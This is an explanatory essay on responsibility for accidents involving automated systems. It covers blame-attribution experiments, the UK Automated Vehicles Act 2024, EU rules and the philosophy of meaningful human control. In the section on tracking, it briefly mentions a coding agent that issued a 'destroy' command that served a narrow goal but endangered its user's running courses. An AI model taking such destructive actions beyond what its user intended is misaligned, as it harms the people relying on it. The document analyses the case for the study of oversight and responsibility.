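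| Machine drives, human can override | 70 | 60 |
| Machine only | 33 | 76 |

The person's score falls by less than six points as they go from driving an ordinary car to monitoring an automated one, then drops by more than half when they can no longer intervene. Beckers and colleagues cite other studies in which people shifted responsibility away from the driver when the car had no wheel, pedals or override switch. People seem to excuse someone the design leaves without controls, but they are much less willing to excuse someone who has controls and is poorly placed to use them. This would explain why judged ability mattered so little in Robyn's case.

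Awad and Levine's main finding is that when both parties err, people blame the machine less than the human. In another of their studies, a machine that drove with a human monitor got 57 blame points, while one that drove with a machine monitor got 68 for the same mistake. The human's score hardly depended on the partner, at 73 to 78 points with a machine and about 74 with another human. Participants therefore blamed the machine less when it had a human partner, but they didn't shift that blame to the human, so the human isn't quite a moral crumple zone here.

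The gap in blame varies widely. Participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine in the two studies described above, and about 11 points more when they read the story as a realistic newspaper article. When Awad and Levine repeated the newspaper study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points. It was also small, at 3.6 points, when the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. Awad and Levine stress that 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the national sample blamed the human more. That consistency makes the direction of the effect more credible, but the effect in the national sample is still very small, and that sample is the best guide to what the public thinks.

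Awad and Levine predict that juries will tend to let manufacturers off when both parties err, and suggest that the federal government may need to set safety standards instead. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for this prediction, and the Key Largo jury still found Tesla liable even though it gave the driver two-thirds of the fault. The ratings are also hard to convert into a jury's percentages, because participants rated each party separately. The human monitor's 70 points and the machine's 60 add up to 130. As shares of that total they would be 54% and 46%, but people might well answer differently if they had to divide a fixed amount.

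In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham report three studies with 628 people on driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This agrees with the swerving story above. In the third study, more blame for one party went with less for the other, so participants seem to have divided blame between the two. Older research is inconsistent too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one experiment in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it.

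### People who do the task and people who watch

All these participants judged somebody else. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) compared people who did a task with people who watched them do it. In their earlier laboratory tests of the responsibility measure, they had studied only the people doing the task.

Sixty engineering students worked in pairs on a simulated factory inspection. The "actor" saw a rectangle whose height roughly indicated whether an item was defective, along with a red or green signal from an alert system. The actor then accepted or rejected the item. The "observer" sat behind the actor and saw the rectangle, the signal, the choice and the result. A correct choice earned a point, rejecting a good item lost a point, and accepting a defective one lost two.

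Each pair inspected 100 items with each of two alert systems. The better system flagged 87% of the defective items and 13% of the good ones, while the weaker system flagged 69% and 31%. The rectangle alone was about as informative as the weaker system. An ideal actor's unique influence would be 12% with the better system and 69% with the weaker one, according to the entropy formula that gave the dairy operator a score of zero.

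The actors behaved much as the formula predicted, and actors and observers broadly agreed on how much the human had contributed. But when results were bad, actors tended to blame the system rather than their own limitations, while observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when judging the actor.

This supports the suspicion that the dairy managers were too hard on their operator, and it is better evidence than the managers' own ratings. The laboratory observers saw every alert and decision, so they couldn't have overlooked the machine for lack of information. Still, the students were playing for points and nobody was harmed. They also rated the human's contribution rather than blame, and a manager can agree that an employee contributed little but still think the employee should have been more careful.

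### An AI teammate or a human one

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked how working with an AI partner affects a person's responsibility. Their four experiments, with about 1,800 people in total, used stories in which a two-member team at a bank makes a harmful mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants. The stories do not indicate which member caused the mistake. In some versions both members are human, and in the others one is an AI system.

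Participants assigned the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this difference to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI acts within limits set by others, so they look to the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this explanation in one of the experiments, and the ratings of autonomy supported it. However, all four experiments used bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues hadn't registered their hypotheses or analyses in advance.

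One of the experiments also varied whose responsibility participants were judging. People who imagined being the employee gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. People who read about another employee gave that person 64 and 55, respectively. Participants were 8 to 10 points more lenient with themselves, which fits the difference between actors and observers in the inspection task. Even so, those who imagined being the employee took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one, so they didn't use the AI as an excuse.

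Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story, with 100 people reading each. In the story, a legal decision turned out badly because it put too little weight on mitigating information. A human reviewer and an AI system had both taken part in the decision. The ratings are on a 7-point scale.

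| What the AI did | What the human reviewer did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and change or reject the recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

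The two results are compatible because they have different baselines. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Liu and Li varied how much the AI did. A reviewer who confirms an AI's recommendation could carry more responsibility than one who confirms a colleague's, but less than someone who did the whole analysis alone.

The stories also differ in how much they reveal about who made the mistake. Nobody can tell in the bank story, but in the legal story, the reviewer who worked out the recommendation alone must have misjudged the evidence, while the one who mainly checked procedure passed on an error that began with the AI. The larger the AI's role, the more of the original mistake is the AI's. Liu and Li emphasise that the human's authority and opportunities to intervene changed along with the AI's role, so their experiment can't show which of these changes lowered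 the human's rating.

The human's rating fell by 1.12 points when the AI began to make recommendations, and by only another 0.57 when the human's job shrank to a procedural check. In the middle version the reviewer could still reject anything (about level 4 on the ten-level scale), so readers must be responding to more than formal authority. They also thought the reviewer in that version had less control (3.94, down from 5.07), perhaps because they expected a person given a recommendation to follow it.

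Liu and Li's figures should be read with some caution. Eighteen of the 318 people they first recruited are missing from the results, and the surviving records don't show why, or whether those people had already read a version of the story. The responsibility score also averages questions about legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors, which people could reasonably answer differently. The differences between the versions are probably too large to be due to the 18 missing people, but reporting them to two decimal places overstates how precisely their size is known.

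### What readers assume about the human's duties

A single phrase about supervision can change how people assign responsibility. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents about harm in medicine or war. Some participants read about an AI system or robot "supervised by a human", and others read about one that was "completely autonomous". Participants held the supervisor more responsible when the system was supervised, and held the other parties connected with it, such as its manufacturer, more responsible when it was autonomous.

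When a scenario doesn't mention supervision, readers have to decide for themselves whether the human has a duty to supervise. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine a self-driving ambulance whose crew would not have to use the steering wheel or pedals. The staff then chose who would be most responsible for a crash: the crew, the fire department, the driving system and its manufacturer, or somebody else.

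Of the 34 participants, 21 named the crew for ordinary driving and 19 did for emergency driving. The 18 who named the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. Participants clearly trusted the vehicle less for emergency driving, but this hardly affected whom they held responsible.

These respondents could one day be the crew, so they weren't trying to shift blame onto others. They may have been carrying over a duty from their present work, where whoever drives the ambulance is responsible for how it moves. The definition they received left out whether the crew could stop the vehicle and whether anyone had to watch the road while treating a patient. Thirty-four people from one station can't represent a profession, and asking the same question twice in a row probably encouraged some of them to repeat their answer. Still, the survey suggests that people with experience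 of a job don't necessarily lower their expectations when a machine takes over part of it.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Zhai and colleagues in which people assigned less responsibility to the human as vehicle automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control. Another study they cite found that people still held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen that harm was possible. Participants in the first study seem to have been judging how the human drove, while those in the second seem to have been judging the decision to ride in the vehicle, which a person can make even without being able to steer.

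### Blame and deserved blame

Evidence that most people would blame the operator helps predict what will happen to operators. A defence lawyer can use it to prepare for a jury, a union to negotiate over a monitoring job, and a regulator to see that the public may not direct its anger at the manufacturer. The ratings are limited as predictions because participants know that nobody was hurt. Awad and Levine add that real accidents come with emotional details and published opinions that a vignette leaves out. They also note that, in the research they reviewed, invented and real cases differed mostly in how people themselves would act, and less in how they judged others.

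A majority can be wrong about whether an operator deserves blame, sometimes because they misjudge the facts. The observers in the inspection task underestimated how much depended on the alert system, and a manager who makes the same mistake will judge an employee unfairly. People can also hold conflicting opinions, which would be hard to turn into a fair rule. Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, although they mostly doubted that punishment would deter such systems or give them what they deserved. They also opposed letting AI systems own assets, which a system would need to pay compensation.

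But researchers can't show that the public is wrong just by comparing its ratings with a formula. Beckers and colleagues' rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability is also a moral claim, and some of their participants reasonably objected that Robyn had agreed to supervise the car. If people know the relevant facts and still reject the rule, that counts somewhat against it.

A better experiment could at least test whether people blame Robyn because they don't know what the job demands. Researchers could tell half the participants how long drivers need to take over, how quickly their attention fades, and how many seconds Robyn had. If these participants blamed Robyn much less than the others did, much of the original blame probably came from ignorance of those facts. If not, the remaining disagreement would be about how much responsibility people take on when they agree to supervise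 a machine, which another survey couldn't settle.

Operators have to decide whether to accept such a job before anybody settles that dispute. A fire service staff member in Himeji wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be responsible for a crash that happened while the system was in control.

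## The UK Automated Vehicles Act: assigning responsibility by role

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses much of the Himeji staff member's objection to automated driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, a company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat generally can't be guilty of an offence for the way it drives. The Act sets each party's duties before the journey starts, so a court has less need to work out how much each of them influenced a crash.

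The Act became law in May 2024, but by late 2026 no car had the authorisation these rules depend on. For now, we can judge the rules only by their wording and the government's draft policies.

### Only cars that need no monitor

Before authorising a car, the transport secretary must decide that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and conditions. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". This puts the threshold for autonomous travel roughly between SAE levels 2 and 3.

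Rafaela Vasquez's test car and George McGee's Tesla both needed someone to watch the road, so neither would have qualified as self-driving under the Act. In Britain, Vasquez and McGee would have been ordinary drivers, without the Act's protection.

If a car qualifies, the authorisation lists each self-driving feature, where it can operate, and how it switches on and off. It also specifies whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", a person who is in position to drive but isn't driving.

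| Role | Who has it | Main duties | What they don't answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A company (or, less likely, an individual) that stands behind the car | Keep the car safe and legal whenever it drives itself; give the government accurate safety information | Infractions that result wholly from a licensed operator's failure |
| User-in-charge | The person in the driver's seat while the feature is on | Stay awake, sober and licensed; take over when the car demands it; park legally and pay tolls | The way the car drives |
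| Licensed operator | Normally a company that oversees journeys with no user-in-charge | Detect and deal with problems during the journey | Keeping the software fit to drive, which is the self-driving entity's duty |

The licensed operator is a business, not the person who watches or assists the car. If robotaxis blocked a British city during a power cut and the response was slow, the licensed company would be responsible for the delay, whichever assistants were on duty. Running a car on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

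The user-in-charge has less to do than someone monitoring the system, but can't behave like a passenger. According to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, users-in-charge may take their eyes off the road and watch the car's built-in screen, which goes blank when they have to take over. They may not use a phone, presumably because the car can't turn it off. The department asked whether the government should relax any of these rules, and whether users-in-charge need special training.

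### What the company answers for

Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or bring a penalty charge, if a person were in control. The government can then order the self-driving entity to fix the problem, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and can also suspend the car's authorisation. It doesn't have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

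Because these sanctions are civil, driving that might have sent a person to prison can end in a fine for a company. Some victims' families will probably find that hard to accept, but convicting the user-in-charge would punish someone for driving they had no duty to monitor.

The Act reserves its heavier criminal penalties for companies that mislead the government. Giving false safety information or withholding required information carries up to five years in prison, and a senior manager who consents to it is also guilty. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

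The aggravated offence would have fit the accusations against Boeing fairly well. Unlike the families of the 737 MAX victims, British prosecutors wouldn't need to prove what anybody would have done with the information, only that a reasonable person would have seen a greater risk. The company could still defend itself by showing that its offence no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the accident.

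### One journey, from switching on to a collision

Suppose a commuter's authorised car reaches its limits on a motorway and warns her that she has ten seconds to take over. The Act calls this warning a transition demand. The Act leaves the length of this period to later regulations, but ten seconds is the minimum in a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. At 70 mph the car covers about 310 metres in that time.

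The table shows how the responsibilities change during the journey. At 8:30 it splits into two versions, one in which she responds and one in which she doesn't.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving | What the commuter must do | Who compensates a person the car hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | She drives onto the motorway | The commuter | Drive | Her insurer, if she was at fault |
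| 8:05 | She switches the feature on | The self-driving entity | Stay awake and fit to drive | The insurer, whoever was at fault |
| 8:30:00 | The car issues a transition demand | The self-driving entity | Get ready and take over | The insurer, whoever was at fault |
| 8:30:04, if she responds | She takes control | The commuter, except for what the car had already caused | Drive carefully and competently | The insurer, though the victim may have to prove fault |
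| 8:30:10, if she doesn't | The car gives a second alert and deals with the situation by itself, probably by stopping | The commuter loses her immunity, unless the car fails to act safely | Take over | The insurer, whoever was at fault |

If the car hits a motorcyclist at 8:20 while she is reading the news on its screen, she has committed no driving offence. She would be guilty of a separate offence if the car had obviously been dangerous when she switched the feature on, for example because a sensor was hanging off. Using an automated car in that state is one of the few ways a user-in-charge can still be guilty of causing a death.

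A collision at 8:30:06, when she is still putting down her coffee, isn't her offence either. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the ten seconds are up.

Suppose instead that she takes the wheel at 8:30:04 and hits a stationary lorry one second later. She commits no offence if the crash resulted from something the car did while it was driving itself, and she then drove as well as could be expected of a careful and competent driver in that situation. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by handing over control just before an impact, which is one of the more obvious ways to turn a driver into a moral crumple zone.

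The case is hardest if she does nothing. The car stops in its lane, and a van runs into it at 8:30:40. The Department for Transport describes the user-in-charge at this point as responsible for the car's driving behaviour, including any consequences of not taking over. The Act's wording seems narrower. It treats her as the driver but doesn't attribute the car's behaviour to her if she didn't actually cause it. Prosecutors would probably have to base their case on her failure to respond, much as they would with a driver who had stopped paying attention.

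She gets her immunity back if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user. The car's authorisation must require it to do this, but whether stopping in a motorway lane counts as dealing safely will depend on regulations that the government has yet to write.

The UK Parliament also put some of the burden of proof on the user. To claim immunity, the commuter must normally prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. If she blames the car for failing to stop safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of this evidence will be in the company's records. The Act allows the government to make companies share their data, but it mentions only public authorities and private businesses, such as insurers, as recipients.

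### Who pays the victim

Compensation falls mainly under an earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated car wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. Victims don't have to prove negligence or a defect in the car, though they may get less if they helped to cause the accident. The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable.

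The 2024 Act will change the definition of a car that is "driving itself" to one that is travelling with an authorised feature engaged. If the feature is still engaged while the car slows down, the insurer has to pay a victim even though the commuter who ignored the demand has lost her immunity. A dispute about her guilt therefore need not delay the compensation.

If she had taken over, the victim's claim would be less simple. The victim would have to establish either that she was negligent or that the car had partly caused the crash before she took the wheel. One insurance policy would probably cover both.

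The commuter can also claim for her own injuries. Her insurer owes her nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when that wasn't appropriate. The insurer could presumably pay her less if she ignored a demand she could have answered. The policy may also exclude her injuries if they result directly from her failure to install an update she knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

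In Britain, victims of a crash involving an authorised car could leave the insurer and the manufacturer to settle the kind of argument that the Key Largo jury had to decide. They couldn't do this if the car was like McGee's, because his needed a driver to supervise it.

### How safe the car has to be

The safety standard is especially important because nobody in the car has to catch its mistakes. The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer with these cars than without them. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

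The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to require the same level of safety as a careful and competent driver, and no more. The department says this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some objected that it was too low for machines that never get tired.

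The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that requiring one would delay cars that might save lives. The second reason is better, because the department concedes that its call for evidence also produced no clear definition of its own standard, careful and competent driving. It plans to test for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions.

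It also cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This suggests that automated cars can be safer than the average driver, but it's weaker evidence that they can be safer than a careful one. The research also covers only one company's cars in the United States. The Act requires the government to report each year on how authorised cars perform, which should show whether good behaviour in tests leads to fewer crashes on British roads.

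### Advertising a car as more capable than it is

The roles work only if people know whether their car is authorised to drive itself. The Act therefore makes it an offence for a business to promote an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse users about whether it can safely drive itself. The government can also reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and directors can be guilty if they agreed to the advertising or neglected to prevent it.

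A company can't defend itself by arguing that its unauthorised car can drive itself, because the Act requires courts to assume that it can't. Companies abroad can commit the offence if they could expect their advertising to reach users in Great Britain.

This part of the Act would be most useful to drivers who overestimate their cars, as McGee did. It might not have changed what he did, because a name or an advertisement is only one source of a driver's beliefs, and months of uneventful driving are probably more persuasive.

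### London's robotaxis still have a driver

The government has begun with taxis and buses. It put regulations for automated passenger services before Parliament in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closed consultation*. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes the resulting permit scheme as part of the first significant group of the Act's provisions to take effect.

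Uber and the British AI company Wayve began carrying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel and without using the Act. The cars operate as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). That driver keeps legal responsibility for the journey, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

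The London drivers therefore have much the same job as Vasquez had, and the user-in-charge's immunity doesn't cover them. The law firm Anthony Gold, in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), thinks the insurer's automatic liability under the 2018 Act probably doesn't apply to a car that someone has to monitor. If so, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi could find it harder to claim compensation if the car had a safety driver than if nobody was in the front seat. No court seems to have ruled on this, and the answer may depend on how the system works.

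Most of the scheme for private cars is not yet in place. The call for evidence on the user-in-charge closed in March 2026, and the consultation on the safety principles closed in September. The government had promised a further consultation on the wider rules, but it had not begun by 24 September, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

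### Two EU approaches

Britain will authorise a car only if it can operate without a human monitor, which is nearly the opposite of the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

Part of the difference arises because Article 14 is a general rule, not a traffic law. Baum and Laux mention a manager who can in theory override a computer's recommendation about whom to hire. That manager may have days to review an application, so it makes sense to require that they have the information and authority to disagree. A person in a car at 70 mph has only seconds, and requiring them to oversee every movement would give them the monitoring job that people do badly.

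Britain's approach, however, depends on being able to test whether the machine is good enough. Regulators can compare how a car and a skilled driver approach a junction. They may find it much harder to specify what a sound hiring decision looks like, and if they can't, it would be rash to remove the human's duty to check the machine's decisions.

The two laws are more alike in the ongoing duties they place on companies. Baum and Laux stress that under the AI Act a system's "provider", the company that develops it or puts it on the market, is responsible for the system's design and updates for as long as it runs. The self-driving entity likewise must keep the car up to standard after selling it. But Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify who pays if human oversight fails.

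Another EU law, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), deals with compensation. It covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but they must still show that the product was defective. With a self-driving car, this could mean an expensive argument about software the victim has never seen. In Britain, the victim can claim from an insurer instead. The insurer may then face the same argument when it tries to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it can better afford the experts.

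### Whether ten seconds is enough

The Act spares users blame for driving they couldn't control, which is fairer than how participants tended to assign blame in Robyn's case. It is least convincing around the transition demand, when a person who had no duty to watch the road acquires a duty to drive. The draft safety principles don't cover this moment, and the Department for Transport intends to address it elsewhere.

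Under the Act, the period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, so far as is reasonably practicable. The demand must also be perceptible to users with disabilities. Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study suggests that ten seconds would be too short for some people. The department has asked whether there should be a fixed minimum, and whether the period should vary with the user or the situation. The latest draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their own.

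A variable notice period seems sensible. A car nearing the end of its permitted route could give a minute's notice, while one with a failing sensor may have only a few seconds. In the second case, the car's ability to stop safely without help matters far more than whether the user gets eight seconds or twelve. If the car can always stop safely, a user who responds slowly may cause nothing worse than a traffic jam.

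The best reason for ending the user's immunity is that users might otherwise go to sleep, and a car that stops in traffic still puts others at some risk. Porter and colleagues require that a duty be achievable, and someone who is awake can respond to a loud alarm within a generous period, so it seems fair to expect this of users. But because the rule is fixed, immunity ends at the same moment for a person who ignored the alarm and for one who was trying to respond and needed three more seconds. If the regulations don't make allowances for the second person, courts or prosecutors will have to.

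### Knowing who is driving

A user may also be wrong about whether the car is driving itself. Many cars will probably have an ordinary assistance system as well as an authorised self-driving feature. Suppose the commuter presses the wrong button, sees the wheel turn by itself and picks up her newspaper. Her honest belief that the authorised feature is on doesn't give her immunity, which applies only when the feature is actually on.

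The Act treats other mistakes more leniently. A user keeps her protection if the government has withdrawn the car's authorisation and she couldn't reasonably have known. She also keeps it if the feature stays on outside its permitted area, unless she knew that someone had deliberately tampered with the car to cause this. The company therefore bears the risk that the feature operates outside its limits, although the driver is still responsible for reading the dashboard correctly.

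This division is fair only if the dashboard is hard to misread. The Act helps a little, since each authorisation must specify how a feature switches on and off, and must make it possible to tell which feature was engaged at any moment. In a British version of the Key Largo case, investigators would at least have an official answer about what pressing the accelerator did. But they would find it in the records afterwards, and the driver needs to know while driving.

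The Department for Transport has asked whether transition demands should look and sound the same in every make of car. They probably should, and so should the signal that the car has started driving itself. People borrow and rent cars, and a driver who has learned one manufacturer's symbols could easily misunderstand another's.

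## Meaningful human control: responsibility without operating the machine

The Automated Vehicles Act lets regulators sanction a company when a car drives itself badly, but it leaves open whether any person deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that there may be nobody who deserves blame when a sufficiently autonomous machine harms someone.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. He was thinking of machines that learn, as de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, explains, because they can change the rules they follow after people have finished building them. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, which Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises. Combined, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

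1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator of a highly autonomous machine can't control or predict what it does.
3. Nobody else can either, including the people who programmed it or ordered its use.
4. The machine can't be to blame, because it can't respond to blame or suffer punishment.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame.

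The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to answer for this kind of harm. Nobody is to blame for a lightning strike, and we don't usually think anything is missing. John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", which de Jong discusses, partly supplies the missing premise. When a robot injures someone, people want to punish a wrongdoer and may find no suitable one. This explains why the absence of blame would bother us, but it doesn't justify that reaction.

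Santoni de Sio and colleagues list three problems besides the difficulty of assigning blame: people may be unable to explain what a system did, public officials may be unable to account for it to citizens, and there may be nobody able or motivated to prevent harm. The last seems the most serious because it makes another accident more likely.

### Which step each reply denies

Nyholm denies step 1 as it stands. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random, they can't predict or control what it will do, but we can still hold them responsible for the harm. They could foresee that the device might injure somebody, and that is enough even if they couldn't foresee the particular injury.

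This seems to defeat the simplest version of the argument. A gap could remain if the risk was unforeseeable or small enough to be reasonable to take, but in those cases it is less obvious that anyone should be blamed.

Nyholm also rejects steps 2 and 3 for most current machines, because people start them, supervise them, and can stop or update them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, accept step 1 but deny that step 3 has to be true. On their view, a badly designed system may leave nobody in control, but designers can prevent this without giving anyone manual controls.

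Other replies do not dispute the premises. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom Nyholm discusses, propose that everyone who uses an automated car should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose the same risk. This addresses compensation but not blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes a "control gap", which people close by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable. Closing that gap is probably the better aim for a designer, but it is little help to an investigator after a system has hurt somebody.

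### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep such control but hadn't defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

They start from a theory of ordinary responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a very good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so the first condition fails. Brainwashing is a case where the second fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the two conditions to systems made up of people and machines:

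- Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and with the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances, so a good record isn't enough to establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A depot truck whose owners want it to protect people could have the same fault. If it stops only for yellow safety vests, it may never hit anyone until a visitor arrives without one.

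A system can also have accurate data and still act against what people want. MCAS failed in both ways on the Lion Air flight, because it responded to a false reading and then counteracted the captain's corrections.

The theory doesn't specify whose reasons matter, which could be those of an operator, a designer or a legislator. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges these reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. A driver's intention to turn left is close to the car's behaviour, while society's interest in safe roads is more distant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can follow the close reasons perfectly and fail the distant ones. Alexey Grigorev's coding agent came near to this with a "destroy" command that suited his immediate aim of removing duplicates but not his larger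 aim of keeping the courses running.

Tracing bases a person's responsibility for an outcome on an earlier decision. A driver may be too drunk to react when a child steps into the road, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, Rafaela Vasquez could no longer stop by the time she looked up, so her responsibility goes back to her decision to look away.

With automated systems, responsibility can also trace back to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Pilots should check in advance, or have someone check for them, that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to. But they can't inspect everything themselves, so they have to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of those people failed in their duty, the pilot may not be responsible for the accident. The Lion Air pilots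 could have read their whole manual without learning about MCAS, so Boeing is responsible for their not knowing about it.

### In control from an office

Suppose a depot's safety manager decides how close the trucks may come to people. She tests the trucks around people with and without yellow vests, and she can change the trucks' settings or take them out of service. She knows what their sensors tend to miss, and accepts that she will have to answer for an injury she should have prevented. If the trucks reliably behave as she has good reason to want, she can meet both conditions from her office, even on her day off.

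She would probably count as having less control on a traditional engineering account. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into strategic planning (such as choosing a route), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking), and operational control of the steering and brakes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this division can count people as in control too easily, since someone who only picks the destination would still have strategic control. They also want to include people it leaves out, such as designers and policy-makers, if the vehicle responds to their plans.

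A driver with both hands on the wheel may be less able to meet the tracing condition than the safety manager. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a manufacturer that knows the limits of its car and of ordinary drivers but passes the responsibility to the buyer in its terms and conditions. The buyer accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the car or their own ability to take over. The tracing condition fails because neither party has both the understanding and the awareness of responsibility.

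George McGee's position at Key Largo was similar, because he knew he was the driver but misjudged what Autopilot would do. This doesn't excuse him, since he didn't need to understand the software to know that he couldn't see the road while looking for his phone. A failure of meaningful control is a fault in the whole arrangement, but a person in it can still have behaved recklessly.

### Scoring a car with two modes

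Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the evaluation cascade, a method that Simeon Calvert and colleagues devised in 2019 to score the tracing condition. An evaluator scores each person involved with the car on four aspects, using a six-point scale, and keeps the highest score for each aspect. The evaluator then goes through the aspects in order, carrying forward the lowest of these scores so far. The table gives the published scores, out of 5, for a car that either a person or its software can drive.

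| Aspect | What the evaluator asks | Score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Is someone or something controlling the car's movements? | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | Is a person involved? | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding of the system | Does a person understand what the system can do and how to use it? | 2 | 2 |
| Moral awareness | Does a person understand their own responsibility for what it does? | 2 | 2 |

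The first row is easy to satisfy because either the person or the software is driving. The second row scores nearly as high. Traceability fails at the third row, where the evaluator finds a person who doesn't understand enough. The fourth row scores just as low, and the final score is 2. Averaging the rows would have given 3.25 and hidden the weak scores behind the strong ones for control and involvement.

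The break in the third row partly concerns who is responsible for teaching drivers. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

However, the scoring rule keeps the highest score for each aspect separately, so two people can pass the test together when neither could pass it alone. If an engineer scores 5 for understanding and 1 for moral awareness, and a driver scores the reverse, the cascade records 5 for both aspects, even though this is the split that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn about. It would be better to take each person's lower score and then keep the highest of those, which in this example is 1.

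### Nyholm's collaborations and de Jong's reply

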